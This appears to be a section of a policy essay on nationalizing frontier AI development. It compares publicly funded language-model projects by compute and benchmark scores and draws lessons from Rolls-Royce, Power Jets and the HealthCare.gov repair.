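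The team members were civil servants in a laboratory that the government owned and ran, so they had none of the freedoms that contractor-run laboratories have. They could move quickly because they had money they could redirect, experts from several fields in one building, a partner they had worked with before, and a centre that had spent years on related viruses. Anthony Fauci, who helped set up the centre, told Traficonte that it was able "to turn on a dime". Its speed still depended on the problem. This project took nine weeks, but after more than 25 years the centre has not completed its original task, a vaccine against HIV, which nobody has yet produced.

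The emergency helped as well. Political leaders wanted a vaccine, so no one was going to let paperwork delay it. Later leaders can withdraw that support just as quickly. In August 2025, under a new health secretary, the government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

A frontier lab has to work at this pace all the time. Livermore's progress since 2022 probably shows better how fast a good public laboratory with a working machine normally works. After the first ignition, Livermore took about eight months to set its next yield record, then six or seven months to set another, then 14. Its yield rose 2.7-fold in 28 months, which is impressive for fusion, but a frontier lab that went 14 months without a better model would probably fall well behind.

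## What happened when public bodies trained language models?

Several public bodies have trained large language models, which is a frontier lab's central task. Their results are more direct evidence about a nationalized developer than public projects in benefits systems, lasers or vaccines. But there are only a handful of cases, and few of the teams had the money or the instructions to build a frontier model, so a weaker model isn't necessarily a failure.

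### A trillion parameters planned, 7 billion trained

In late 2023, trade publications reported that Argonne would train a trillion-parameter model for science on Aurora, the supercomputer that had been delayed by a wait for Intel's chips. The researchers on the project, called AuroraGPT, planned a series of models, the largest with 400 billion parameters or more. They reported training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens.

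A common rule of thumb gives the compute this took. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

That is very little work for Aurora. Each of its 63,744 graphics chips can do up to 458 trillion operations a second in the lower-precision arithmetic that suits AI, according to *AERIS* (2025), which describes an Argonne model for predicting weather. At that speed, the chips would finish AuroraGPT's calculations in 48 minutes. Real training runs are slower, but at a third of the top speed the job would still take less than two and a half hours.

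Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about six weeks on all of Aurora at the same efficiency. Aurora was therefore fast enough for the stated plan. Getting enough time on it was probably harder, because a six-week run would have shut out every other project. Argonne later used Aurora for AERIS, but AERIS is a weather model, which is closer to a science laboratory's normal work than a general language model is.

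### How Switzerland turned a supercomputer into an AI cluster

Switzerland got much further. EPFL and ETH Zurich, its two federal technology universities, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team published the models, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data.

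The project began with Alps, a new supercomputer at CSCS with about 11,000 Nvidia chips. The researchers wanted to find out whether they could train a large model on public equipment, and to show that they could build one while respecting the wishes of the people whose text it learned from. This account comes from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Antoine Bosselut, one of the project's leaders, co-wrote.

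Alps serves many sciences, so the engineers had to turn part of it into an AI cluster while other groups kept using the rest. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong.

Storage was one of the main problems. The training data filled 63 terabytes, and thousands of programs read it at once from disks shared with unrelated projects. Training speed varied widely until the team moved the data to faster solid-state storage. Some of these problems returned with the 8-billion-parameter model, which used fewer chips but processed text faster.

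Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results over the network, where a subtler fault left short control messages stuck behind bulk data. Engineers from CSCS and its suppliers traced this to a software library that was sending those messages at the wrong priority, and fixed it.

Training jobs also crashed. A bug in an Nvidia compiler made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start. The operating system filled the graphics chips' memory with copies of files, leaving too little for the model. A bug in the Linux kernel kept bringing nodes down in the middle of long jobs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel version validated for Alps still contained it. Many government IT departments face similar delays in getting fixes. The CSCS engineers patched Nvidia's driver to avoid the bug rather than wait for a new validated version.

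Some faults appear only at scale. During later work on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, two programs on one node would sometimes choose the same network port and crash. The chance was about 0.6% in small tests. If that is the chance for each node, then on 256 nodes the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁵⁶ ≈ 79%

This is close to the 78% Coles and colleagues give. A team that has only run small jobs may never see such a bug, which is one reason experience with large runs is hard to replace.

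Events outside the computer also caused delays. A storm interrupted the cooling system, which draws water from Lake Lugano, and researchers competing for a supercomputing prize also needed the machine. When the team contacted many websites to check whether their owners allowed AI training, internet providers raised the alarm because the traffic looked like an attack.

The main training still took only from March to early August 2025, after preparations that began in 2024. CSCS could move nodes between groups of users by changing labels in its management software, and it lent the project extra nodes to meet the release date. The main training run was smoother than K2-Horizon's. The error never jumped badly, and the team had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model because of an invalid value only once, probably after a hardware fault.

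### Did the public centre waste its chips?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million chip-hours. The average speed of each chip was therefore

6.74 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 3.12 × 10¹⁴

or 312 trillion operations a second. The chip's nominal peak is 989 trillion, so the team got about 32% of it. CSCS also limits each chip's electricity, which puts the nominal peak out of reach.

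Meta needed 6.4 million chip-hours to train Llama 3 70B, according to Lu and colleagues. That model is the same size as the Swiss one and learned from a similar amount of text, so by the rule of thumb Meta's chips averaged about 273 trillion operations a second. The Swiss centre thus used its chips about as well as Meta had for that model a year or so earlier. Meta did better with its largest Llama 3 model, for which it reported 38% to 43% of the chips' peak speed.

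The comparison isn't exact, because organisations count hours differently. The Swiss figure leaves out time spent on failures, downtime and loading the model. With those included, the team thinks a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million chip-hours at an average of 21% of peak. Even 21% isn't evidence that a public body couldn't run a large training job competently.

### How good are the Swiss models?

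The team released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026. It had trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, taught it to interpret images and sound, and added an optional mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions with other models whose parameters anyone can download. The table gives percentages with the reasoning mode off.

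| Model | Builder | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) | Swiss topics (SwitzerlandQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Swiss public institutions | 70.1 | 27.8 | 46.6 | 67.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public institutions | 76.5 | 52.9 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| EuroLLM 22B | EU-funded consortium | 69.0 | 38.0 | 51.6 | 66.3 |
| K2-V2 70B | State-funded university in Abu Dhabi | 88.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 71.2 |
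| OLMo 3.1 32B | US non-profit | 80.1 | 65.3 | 86.9 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 90.5 | 78.7 | 92.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba | 89.5 | 74.9 | 96.2 | 74.3 |

The new version is a large improvement, but Google and Alibaba do better with models less than half its size, even on questions about Switzerland. Apertus 1.5 70B still trails with its reasoning mode on. It scored 21.7% on a 2025 mathematics contest, while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 69.1%. The companies' models in the table are small ones that they give away, and their best models are further ahead.

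Apertus looks better at handling many languages, which was one of its makers' goals. Before any fine-tuning, the first 70-billion-parameter version averaged 52.7% on six multilingual tests, close to Qwen3.5's 53.6%. Bilingual judges also rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, which has so few speakers that companies have little commercial reason to serve them. The small Apertus 1.5 model scored 77 out of 100, while EuroLLM scored 3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral scored zero.

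The Abu Dhabi government funds Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which built K2-V2 and later K2-Horizon. K2-V2 is the same size as Apertus, and its makers are just as open about how they trained it, but it beats Apertus 1.5 on all four tests in the table. Since another publicly funded team did so much better, public funding can't be the main reason for Apertus's low scores.

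### Compute explains only part of the gap

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is at most about 15 times as much as Apertus 1.0:

10²⁶ / (6.74 × 10²⁴) ≈ 14.8

This gap is smaller than the difference in ability might suggest. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' abilities. Comparing Apertus with other models also suggests this. The estimates in this table use the rule of thumb, except for the Apertus and Claude figures. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, these estimates count only the parameters used.

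| Model | Final training compute (operations) | Compared with Apertus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT 7B (Argonne) | 8.4 × 10²² | 1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (US non-profit) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 17% |
| K2-Horizon (Abu Dhabi) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese company) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 49% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B (Switzerland) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | under 10²⁶ | under 15 times |

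OLMo 3.1 beats Apertus 1.5 on three of the four tests, and it used about a sixth of the compute of the first Apertus. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open models in the world when it came out in December 2024, nine months before the first Apertus, and it used half as much compute as that model.

Some of the difference is in method. DeepSeek used a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster than the usual 16-bit kind. The Swiss team considered a mixture of experts but hadn't tested the design enough to risk using it. It tried 8-bit arithmetic late in the main run and trained 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the error rose sharply, and the team went back to the slower method.

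The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, may have done more damage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect they set it too low for the large model. Lowering the rate near the end of a run usually brings a clear improvement, but it made little difference for this model. They write that a tight schedule left them no time to work out a proper rule for the rate or try more values at scale.

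Under the K2 team's square-root rule, the learning rate for 70 billion parameters should be about a third of the rate for 8 billion, but the Swiss team used an eleventh. The two teams used different training methods, so the rule may not carry over exactly, but it supports the Swiss team's suspicion that the rate was too low. The test scores also support it. Before fine-tuning, the larger model scored 61.8% on the general knowledge test, only 2.5 percentage points more than the smaller one, despite using nine times the compute. Apertus 1.5 started from the larger model, and Xu and colleagues write that the learning rate it inherited reduced how much it could learn about images.

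A frontier lab would normally settle a question like this with experiments before the main run. The Swiss team tested each major design choice on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the choices it kept let a slightly larger model learn as much from 30–40% less text. Each test used about 1/7,500 of the main run's compute, and the team did not have time for larger tests.

The compute for a final run excludes all such work. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI in 2024 implies about ten times as much. For Apertus 1.5, CSCS allocated 9 million chip-hours, not counting idle time and related projects. The logged main runs used about 2 million, which gives a ratio of about 4.5, though the total also covers fine-tuning and testing. If a lab with a 10²⁶-operation model followed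 OpenAI's pattern, it would use another 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations on other research. That is about 140 times the compute of Apertus 1.0's main run, whereas the lab's final run alone would be about 15 times as large.

Data matters too. The Swiss team removed text from any site whose owner had opted out of AI training by January 2025, including text collected years earlier. It also left out material with restrictive licences, and about 40% of its training text was in languages other than English. K2-Horizon's makers relied heavily on synthetic text, and the compute needed to make it isn't included in figures for the final training run. A state-owned lab would probably face more pressure than a private one to follow the Swiss rules on consent, though nobody has measured how much those rules hurt Apertus's performance.

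The team was small, and many of its members soon left. The first report lists 17 core members and three leaders. All three leaders stayed for version 1.5, but only six of the 17 were in the new core team of 23. This turnover is normal at a university, where doctoral students graduate, but it would be a serious loss for a frontier lab because the people who left had just learned from the large training run.

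Sharing Alps also slowed the second version. Another project took over the whole machine for about two weeks, and the team could train only at night and at weekends. The three main stages of the 70-billion-parameter run were split into 101 separate pieces averaging a little over seven hours. Private runs also stop often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, about one every three hours, though on far more chips. Meta's engineers could restart at once, but the Swiss team sometimes had to wait its turn.

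Most of these handicaps came from the project's schedule, budget and shared machine. A government could remove them by giving a lab its own cluster, a year of experiments and permanent research jobs. The Swiss government gave Apertus none of these, so the project's results don't show how much difference they would make.

### Singapore and Abu Dhabi

Singapore's government decided to develop its own language models in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, mainly so that people in Singapore would learn how to build them. The team started with two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which it trained from scratch and released in late 2023 as SEA-LION. It couldn't adapt Meta's first Llama model because the licence ruled out commercial use.

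By the second version, companies had released better models with looser licences. They had also increased the size of their models and training data too quickly for a government team limited to legally usable text to keep up. The team therefore gave existing models further training in Southeast Asian languages. It trained the largest, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, on another 200 billion tokens in about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly one-eightieth of what Apertus took. Users then said they couldn't afford to run models that big, and the fourth version went down to 27 billion parameters.

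Lu and colleagues, some of whom led SEA-LION, write that it didn't need to compete with frontier models. The project was a sensible use of public money, because Meta had already paid for the general abilities and Singapore paid for languages that Meta had neglected, such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. But since SEA-LION's later versions relied on Meta's work, they are weak evidence about whether Singapore could train a leading model from scratch.

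Abu Dhabi is a better test because money was less of a problem. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was the largest model that anyone could download. It had 180 billion parameters, and training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The institute trained the model on Amazon's cloud, so it didn't have to build a cluster. Its later models were smaller. Falcon 3 has 10 billion parameters and Falcon-H1 has 34 billion, though Falcon-H1 took about as much compute as Falcon 180B.

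Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It still uses American chips, and to get them it accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that money alone doesn't buy know-how, among other things, and that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on course to build frontier models independently.

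K2-Horizon, from a university in Abu Dhabi, is evidence that a publicly funded team can get close to the frontier. The Emirates still depend on foreign chips, so K2-Horizon doesn't refute Woodward and Rogoyski's point about independence. But American buyers of American chips don't have that problem, and K2-Horizon is a more encouraging example than Falcon for a nationalized US developer.

### Do private firms lead even in China?

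The evidence supports Cowen's claim that private companies built the best models even in China. Lu and colleagues list recent large models from the companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, StepFun, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Their list isn't a complete ranking, but no state laboratory has a model as well regarded as these.

China has state-backed laboratories that train language models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. It was a mixture-of-experts model, so it took less compute to train than its parameter count suggests. Few people ever used it. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory makes the InternLM and Intern-S1 models. It built Intern-S1, a scientific model from 2025, from a language model that Alibaba had already trained, much as Singapore had started with Meta's.

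Companies have since gone well beyond this. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test by British and American government evaluators in which models had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the leading American models got to step 28.5.

However, the line between public and private is less clear than Cowen's argument requires. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led Wu Dao, helped found Zhipu, and other researchers from the project later started or joined AI companies. Government funds have invested in several of these companies. The Beijing academy may have helped China more by training future founders than by building models, and comparing models does not measure that contribution.

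Cowen's observation also doesn't show why the companies lead. They may be better managed, as he would expect, but they may also just pay more, buy more chips and have more users to learn from, all of which a state could in principle provide. China's experience does show that a strong state with plenty of engineers doesn't automatically get a leading state laboratory.

### The Genesis Mission after a year

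The United States has the most resources for a public attempt to build a frontier AI lab, but its main programme for AI in science has a different purpose. President Trump launched the programme, called the Genesis Mission, by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train models for scientific fields and build AI agents that can run experiments. The department announced more than $320 million for this work in December 2025 and offered research teams another $293 million in 2026.

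After a year the programme had 297 projects, and companies had contributed $2.4 billion in tools and credits. That is several times those two sums of public money, though companies may value their credits at list price, which is more than the credits cost to provide. The partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Government researchers can use these firms' general models and train their own for narrower subjects such as materials or fusion. The programme does not require the department to train a general model that competes with the companies' models.

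That is a reasonable choice for a science programme, since a laboratory that can borrow a frontier model has little reason to spend years building a worse one. But it also means the government best placed to test whether a public lab could reach the frontier hasn't done so.

The price of a final training run probably isn't what stopped it. Lu and colleagues' figures for OLMo and DeepSeek both imply about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, Apertus 1.0's main run would have cost around $12 million, about a fifth of the annual value of Meta's reported offer to Matt Deitke. A run of 10²⁶ operations at the same speed and price would cost about $180 million, less than the amount in the Energy Department's first Genesis announcement. The experiments before that run could cost ten times as much, and the department would still have to find people who knew which ones to run.

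## Which lessons from government IT would help a nationalized developer, and which would mislead it?

A state could also get people who know which experiments to run by taking over a company that already employs them. That is quite different from building a lab from nothing, so the lessons the state should take from government IT depend on which it does.

### Four forms of state lab

Lu and colleagues describe three ways for a government to build a language model. It can do the work inside a ministry or agency, fund a research institute or national laboratory, or use a company it owns or can steer. Schneier and Sanders's plan to separate research from computing adds a fourth.

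| Form | The state's main task | What its IT record says about that task |
|---|---|---|
| Existing company under state ownership or direction | Keep a working organisation working | Very little |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Choose a good contractor and supervise it without slowing it down | Something, mainly about how the state manages contractors |
| New agency | Recruit, buy and build everything under government rules | A good deal |
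| Public research laboratory plus a computing utility | Run both halves and keep them working together | More about the utility than about the research |

A state that takes over an existing company has to avoid breaking something that already works. IT statistics cover new systems, so they include no cases where an agency took over a successful organisation and only had to leave its staff in place.

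Government involvement could do damage well before the state takes ownership. The Cairo Review expects Washington first to demand reports and tests, then attach conditions to training and release, and then move some development into classified facilities. Researchers might leave at any of these stages.

Schneier and Sanders want local or regional bodies to run AI models as a utility, under strict rules for balancing customers' fees against the need to raise money for investment. That suits running finished models, which is fairly predictable work. Training is harder to separate from research. Lu and colleagues say well-designed training infrastructure can easily double efficiency, but nobody can buy the software for the largest models ready-made. The Swiss team found many of its storage and network faults only by running the training job itself. A lab whose researchers had to send requests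 to a separate utility would probably find such faults more slowly.

### Hallard's takeover, step by step

Hallard traces how a government could win control of a lab and ruin it in the process. This is a thought experiment, with details that Hallard calls invented and mechanisms that Hallard calls real. It starts with a contract dispute. The Pentagon forces Anthropic to supply an existing model on the Pentagon's terms, but within a quarter the model is out of date. The Pentagon then gets the newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance tasks because of the way Anthropic trained it. After a legal fight, the government compels the company to train a version without the refusals, and the lab begins to decline:

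1. Work slows. People stop staying late and write documents to protect themselves. The new version takes twice as long as usual.
2. Three or four key people resign within a month, probably starting with senior researchers who work on making models behave as intended.
3. The lab reorganises. Their replacements have to learn fragile systems, managers lose time, and the delay spreads to other teams.
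4. Funding becomes harder to raise. Investors had valued labs at about 25 times their revenue and now worry about politics, while the lab still owes billions for computing it ordered earlier.
5. The government guarantees the lab's debts. In return it demands board seats, reports and more classified work, which divides the staff into those with security clearances and those without.
6. The shares lose value, so people who came for the money leave. Customers leave too, and the lab loses the data it learned from.

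The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Kahneman and Tversky's warning about multi-step plans applies here because each step sounds plausible. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 26% chance of happening (0.8⁶). But a lab could lose its lead after the second or third step, so the danger is greater than that figure suggests.

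Events in 2026 give a partial test of Hallard's story. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and its June order led the company to switch off its newest models for a time. Yet Schneier and Sanders recount that Anthropic also filed to sell shares to the public that month, amid talk of a trillion-dollar valuation, and in December its models were still among the strongest. Heavy pressure evidently doesn't start the decline by itself. But the government has not publicly forced Anthropic to retrain a model, which is what sets off the resignations in Hallard's story.

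The scenario also depends on rival labs that staff and customers can move to. It fits a hostile takeover of one company much better than a merged national project like Aschenbrenner's or a purchase that the staff welcome.

### Two British engine makers

Rolls-Royce is the best-documented case of a state taking over a research-intensive firm in trouble. *Sustained Innovation* (Lazonick and Prencipe, 2004) begins its account when the company was still private and made a mistake usually associated with government. In 1968 Rolls-Royce promised the American aircraft maker Lockheed a new jet engine, the RB211, at a fixed price of just under £200,000 each, with heavy penalties for delay. Rolls-Royce had already dropped a test programme for a similar design to save money. The new carbon-fibre fan blades then failed a simulated bird strike, and Lockheed's plane grew heavier and needed more thrust.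 The estimated cost of launching the engine rose to £135 million, about twice the original figure, and Rolls-Royce went bankrupt on February 4, 1971.

After buying Rolls-Royce's engine business, the government nearly cancelled the RB211 engine. Before deciding, it asked three veteran Rolls-Royce engineers to assess the engine, and they said it needed another six months and £120 million. The state paid, Lockheed agreed to higher prices, and one of the three, Stanley Hooker, came out of retirement to be technical director. The company had to ask ministers before making any investment above £25 million but otherwise ran its own daily business.

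By 1980 Rolls-Royce had put its 1,000th RB211 into production. Engineers later found they could make the engine powerful enough for much larger aircraft without widening its fan, which saved a great deal of development money. Rolls-Royce's share of the world civil engine market rose from 5% in 1987, when the government sold the company, to 20% in 1990, largely thanks to the RB211.

The success was expensive. Rolls-Royce reportedly received £425 million in state aid up to 1979, and another £437 million by 1988 to launch engines. It repaid £118 million of the second sum. The government raised £1.36 billion from the sale, but high inflation in the 1970s makes these sums hard to compare.

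Development work can survive nationalization, and at Rolls-Royce it probably wouldn't have survived otherwise. But Rolls-Royce's engineers were unusually likely to stay. Many spent their whole careers there, and no other British company could compete with it in the world market for aircraft engines. The case is closest to Schneier and Sanders's scenario, in which the state rescues AI companies that investors have abandoned. It is a much weaker guide to taking over a thriving lab whose staff have offers from competitors.

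The British state bought Power Jets, the small company that built the country's first jet engine under Frank Whittle. In Hansard (1944), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister Stafford Cripps explained that Britain needed a permanent research centre for gas turbines but lacked the labour and materials to build one. He told the directors that the state would either take back the factory it had paid for, which would leave the company idle, or buy the whole business. They agreed to sell, and Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, gives the price as £135,563.

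The government wanted Power Jets to do research while larger companies made the engines. Whittle resigned in January 1946, and the government then turned the company into a state research establishment. Hansard (1946) records that 16 specialist engineers resigned that spring. An opposition member suggested that they had refused to be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants", and the minister did not respond to this. Shepherd gave a different reason in *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry* (1946), which was that the engineers would never again be able to build an engine to their own design.

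Shepherd thought jet engines would have advanced more slowly if Power Jets had kept its monopoly, because Rolls-Royce, de Havilland and others were already improving on its work. The country therefore kept its lead while the state's organisation lost most of the engineers who had created it. A government that took over one AI lab and left its rivals alone might get the same result. That would be tolerable if the government wanted the country to have good AI, but a failure if it wanted to control the best model. Schneier and Sanders's plan carries a similar risk, because it would separate the people who design models from the people who run them.

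Larger studies suggest that state control does more harm than a minority stake. Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe (2018) found that listed European firms spent more on research when the state held a minority of their shares, but less when the state had control. State-owned firms also produced about 10% fewer patents, of similar quality. Castelnovo, studying the European Union between 2011 and 2018, found no significant difference between state-owned and private firms in high-tech manufacturing, but state-owned firms did worse in professional, scientific and technical services. Part of the gap could arise because states often take over companies that are already in trouble. Patents are also a poor measure for AI labs that keep their methods secret. Sanders's commission, with half of each company's stock, would be closer to control than to a minority stake.

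### What broke at HealthCare.gov, and who repaired it

HealthCare.gov opened on October 1, 2013. About 250,000 people used it at once, five times as many as planned, and it began failing within two hours, according to the case study by the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017). The worst bottleneck was the system that created accounts and checked identities. QSSI, the contractor that built this system, later said it hadn't known that every visitor would have to go through it. Programmers also had trouble getting past it, so they couldn't see the larger faults in the main software, which another contractor, CGI Federal, had written.

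Nobody could see the whole system because each contractor monitored its own part and teams worked from separate command centres. An engineer who joined the repair recalled that they often learned from CNN that the site was down. The government shutdown lasted 16 days and left the key offices with about a third of their staff.

On October 22 the health department appointed a new leader for the repair, and the government's chief technology officer recruited several managers and engineers from leading technology firms to work alongside the officials and contractors already there. The enlarged team moved to a single command centre in Maryland and assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. It bought tools to monitor the site and fixed the existing code instead of starting again. CMS put QSSI in charge of coordinating the contractors, ordered backup versions of three important parts, and postponed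 a section for small businesses by a year.

The site was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% of the time by the end of the month. The department met its announced deadline on December 1, just under nine weeks after the launch and less than six weeks after the new leader's appointment.

The repair was less complete than is commonly thought. The site could now handle more than 35,000 people at once, about a seventh of the first-day crowd, and sent others to an online waiting room when it was full. In February 2014 the system still couldn't resolve 2.6 million of the 2.9 million cases where an applicant's details didn't match official records. The estimated value of the six main contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million, partly because CGI Federal's contract required CMS to pay for fixing the company's defects.

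### Incapacity, or capacity that nobody had released?

Most of the officials, contractors and code were the same in November as in September. The main changes were in who could make decisions, who could see the problems and what the team agreed to leave out. One CMS official told the inspector general that the agency "didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge." This suggests that the officials and contractors already had much of the ability to build a working site, and that a few experts with authority helped them use it.

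But the government could have made most of these changes before the launch, and needing a public disaster to prompt them is also a form of incapacity. Outside reviewers had warned CMS, and its staff had become so used to troubled projects that they didn't see how bad this one was. The agency changed course only after the failure led the news and brought ten congressional hearings by the end of November.

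An AI lab might never have such a disaster. If its next model came out three months late and slightly worse than a competitor's, people could keep using the old one. Officials could easily mistake the poor result for bad luck. The rescue team also knew what a working insurance site looked like, whereas researchers trying to make a better model don't know in advance which change will succeed.

The HealthCare.gov team could not have kept up its pace. Some people worked 24-hour shifts and slept in nearby hotels. Staff later reported exhaustion, and several important people left or moved to other programmes. A nationalized developer should copy how the team made decisions, but it can't rely on a team of outsiders who have put their lives on hold.

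### The usual remedies, tested on a lab

Reformers mostly propose the same remedies for government IT. The ratings here are judgements based on the cases in this and earlier sections.

| Remedy | Model research | Cluster operation | Public products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small in-house expert teams | Help, if people stay | Help | Help |
| Authority for technical leaders | Helps, within a budget | Helps | Helps, if policy staff share decisions |
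| Modular design | Hardly matters for the model itself | Helps, if someone oversees the whole | Helps |
| Early testing with users | Helps late in training | Helps, if tests are large enough | Helps a great deal |
| Proven products over bespoke ones | Help a follower, harm a leader | Help with chips, can harm training software | Usually help |
| Fixed scope | Harms | Harms if it rules out newer parts | Helps shortly before a launch |
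| Approval in stages | Harms small experiments, helps with the largest runs | Helps if quick | Helps |

The lesson that carries over best is the value of **small in-house teams**. Engineers at the Swiss supercomputing centre could patch a driver themselves instead of waiting for a supplier, and staff who understand a product can judge a contractor's work. Research needs such people for much longer than a website repair does, because someone who leaves a lab after two months takes with them what they learned from its experiments.

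**Authority for technical leaders** would have prevented much of the trouble at HealthCare.gov. In a lab, a leader who can stop a faulty training run without asking permission saves expensive chip time. But such leaders still need to be held to a budget. Rolls-Royce's engineers risked the company on an unproven blade, and one employee said afterwards that they had to learn it was "not just a playground for engineers to amuse themselves". Public products also raise questions that engineers shouldn't settle alone, such as which users to ban. At the HealthCare.gov command centre, policy staff sat with the programmers and explained what the software was supposed to do.

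**Modular design** means dividing a system into parts that teams can build and replace separately, so that one late part doesn't hold up the rest. A lab can divide its data tools, tests and customer accounts this way, but not most of the model, because training adjusts all the parameters together. A cluster divides more easily, but some faults cross the boundaries, like the Swiss network messages with the wrong priority. HealthCare.gov already had separate parts from separate contractors, but no one was responsible for making them work together.

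**Early testing with users** is the cheapest protection against a bad launch, and an AI app needs it as much as an insurance website does. Users can't tell researchers much about a half-trained model, so the lab relies on experiments with small models until it starts training the model to be helpful. A state lab that cut those experiments to save money would repeat Rolls-Royce's decision to drop its test engine. Researchers are a cluster's users, and they need to test it with very large jobs because the Swiss port fault almost never appeared in small ones.

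Buying **proven products** saves an agency from having to develop its own. Lu and colleagues give governments similar advice about models: follow published designs that have been shown to work. This is sensible for a public model that only needs to be good enough, but a lab that used only published methods could never lead. Buying chips already in production would have avoided most of Aurora's delay, but a frontier lab will probably have to write much of its own training software. Shared products can also fail. CMS had built HealthCare.gov's identity system for several programmes, and later ordered a replacement designed for that site alone.

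**Fixed scope** is the remedy most likely to mislead a lab. CMS kept changing its requirements well into 2013, and freezing them earlier would have left more time for testing. An early freeze would help any product about to launch in the same way. But a fixed research plan forces a team to continue even after an experiment has shown a better approach. Under such a plan, Singapore's team would have had to keep training small models from scratch after better ones had become free to adapt. For a computing cluster, a state can fix the minimum performance and leave the choice of parts open, as NNSA did with El Capitan.

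**Approval in stages** lets a government stop funding a failing project before it has spent the whole budget. It makes sense for a data centre, or for a final training run that might cost around $180 million, and a lab can release products to a few users first. Requiring approval for every experiment could cripple the lab. If 20 experiments each depended on the previous result, and each needed a week for approval, the reviews would add 20 weeks, which is longer than some models stay competitive. For research, a threshold like the £25 million one at Rolls-Royce would work better, with a yearly budget that the lab could spend freely on anything below the threshold.

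Reviews of clusters have to be fast too. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has recently doubled about every seven months, and at that pace it would grow by about a third during a three-month review (2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35).

### Politics and emergencies

Critics could accept everything in that table and still argue that politicians would undo it. The history of Rolls-Royce partly supports them. In 1971 the government agreed to stay out of daily management. After Labour returned to power in 1974, it put the company under a new National Enterprise Board, which the company's chairman saw as a useless extra layer. By 1979 he and the board's head were openly hostile to each other, and the board's head wanted him dismissed. The next government took Rolls-Royce away from the board, whose members all resigned.

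After the US government intervened at General Aniline & Film, a chemical and camera company, in 1942, the Treasury and the Justice Department fought over who should control seized foreign property, Time reported. The company still grew to annual sales of $133 million, according to a later Time article, but sales don't show what happened to its research.

Hallard also warns that managers who depend on officials will start working towards what those officials can see. Officials can see test scores, audit trails and a lab's willingness to accept their terms, but they can't easily see whether its researchers are likely to be ahead in six months. A lab with many private customers would be partly protected, since customers will leave if the model gets worse.

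The RB211 survived the quarrels at Rolls-Royce, so political interference doesn't always ruin technical work. But the company had decades to improve one engine. In AI, several generations of models would come out during a year of fighting between a lab's managers and its overseers.

People who expect more of the state point out that it can drop its own rules in an emergency. On the day Rolls-Royce went bankrupt, a British government that had promised to stop supporting failing companies announced that it would buy the company's engine business. CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture without the full competition the law normally requires, and Accenture started work in January 2014, about a month after presenting its proposal. A nationalized developer could probably get similar exemptions for buying chips or hiring researchers if leaders believed the country was in danger.

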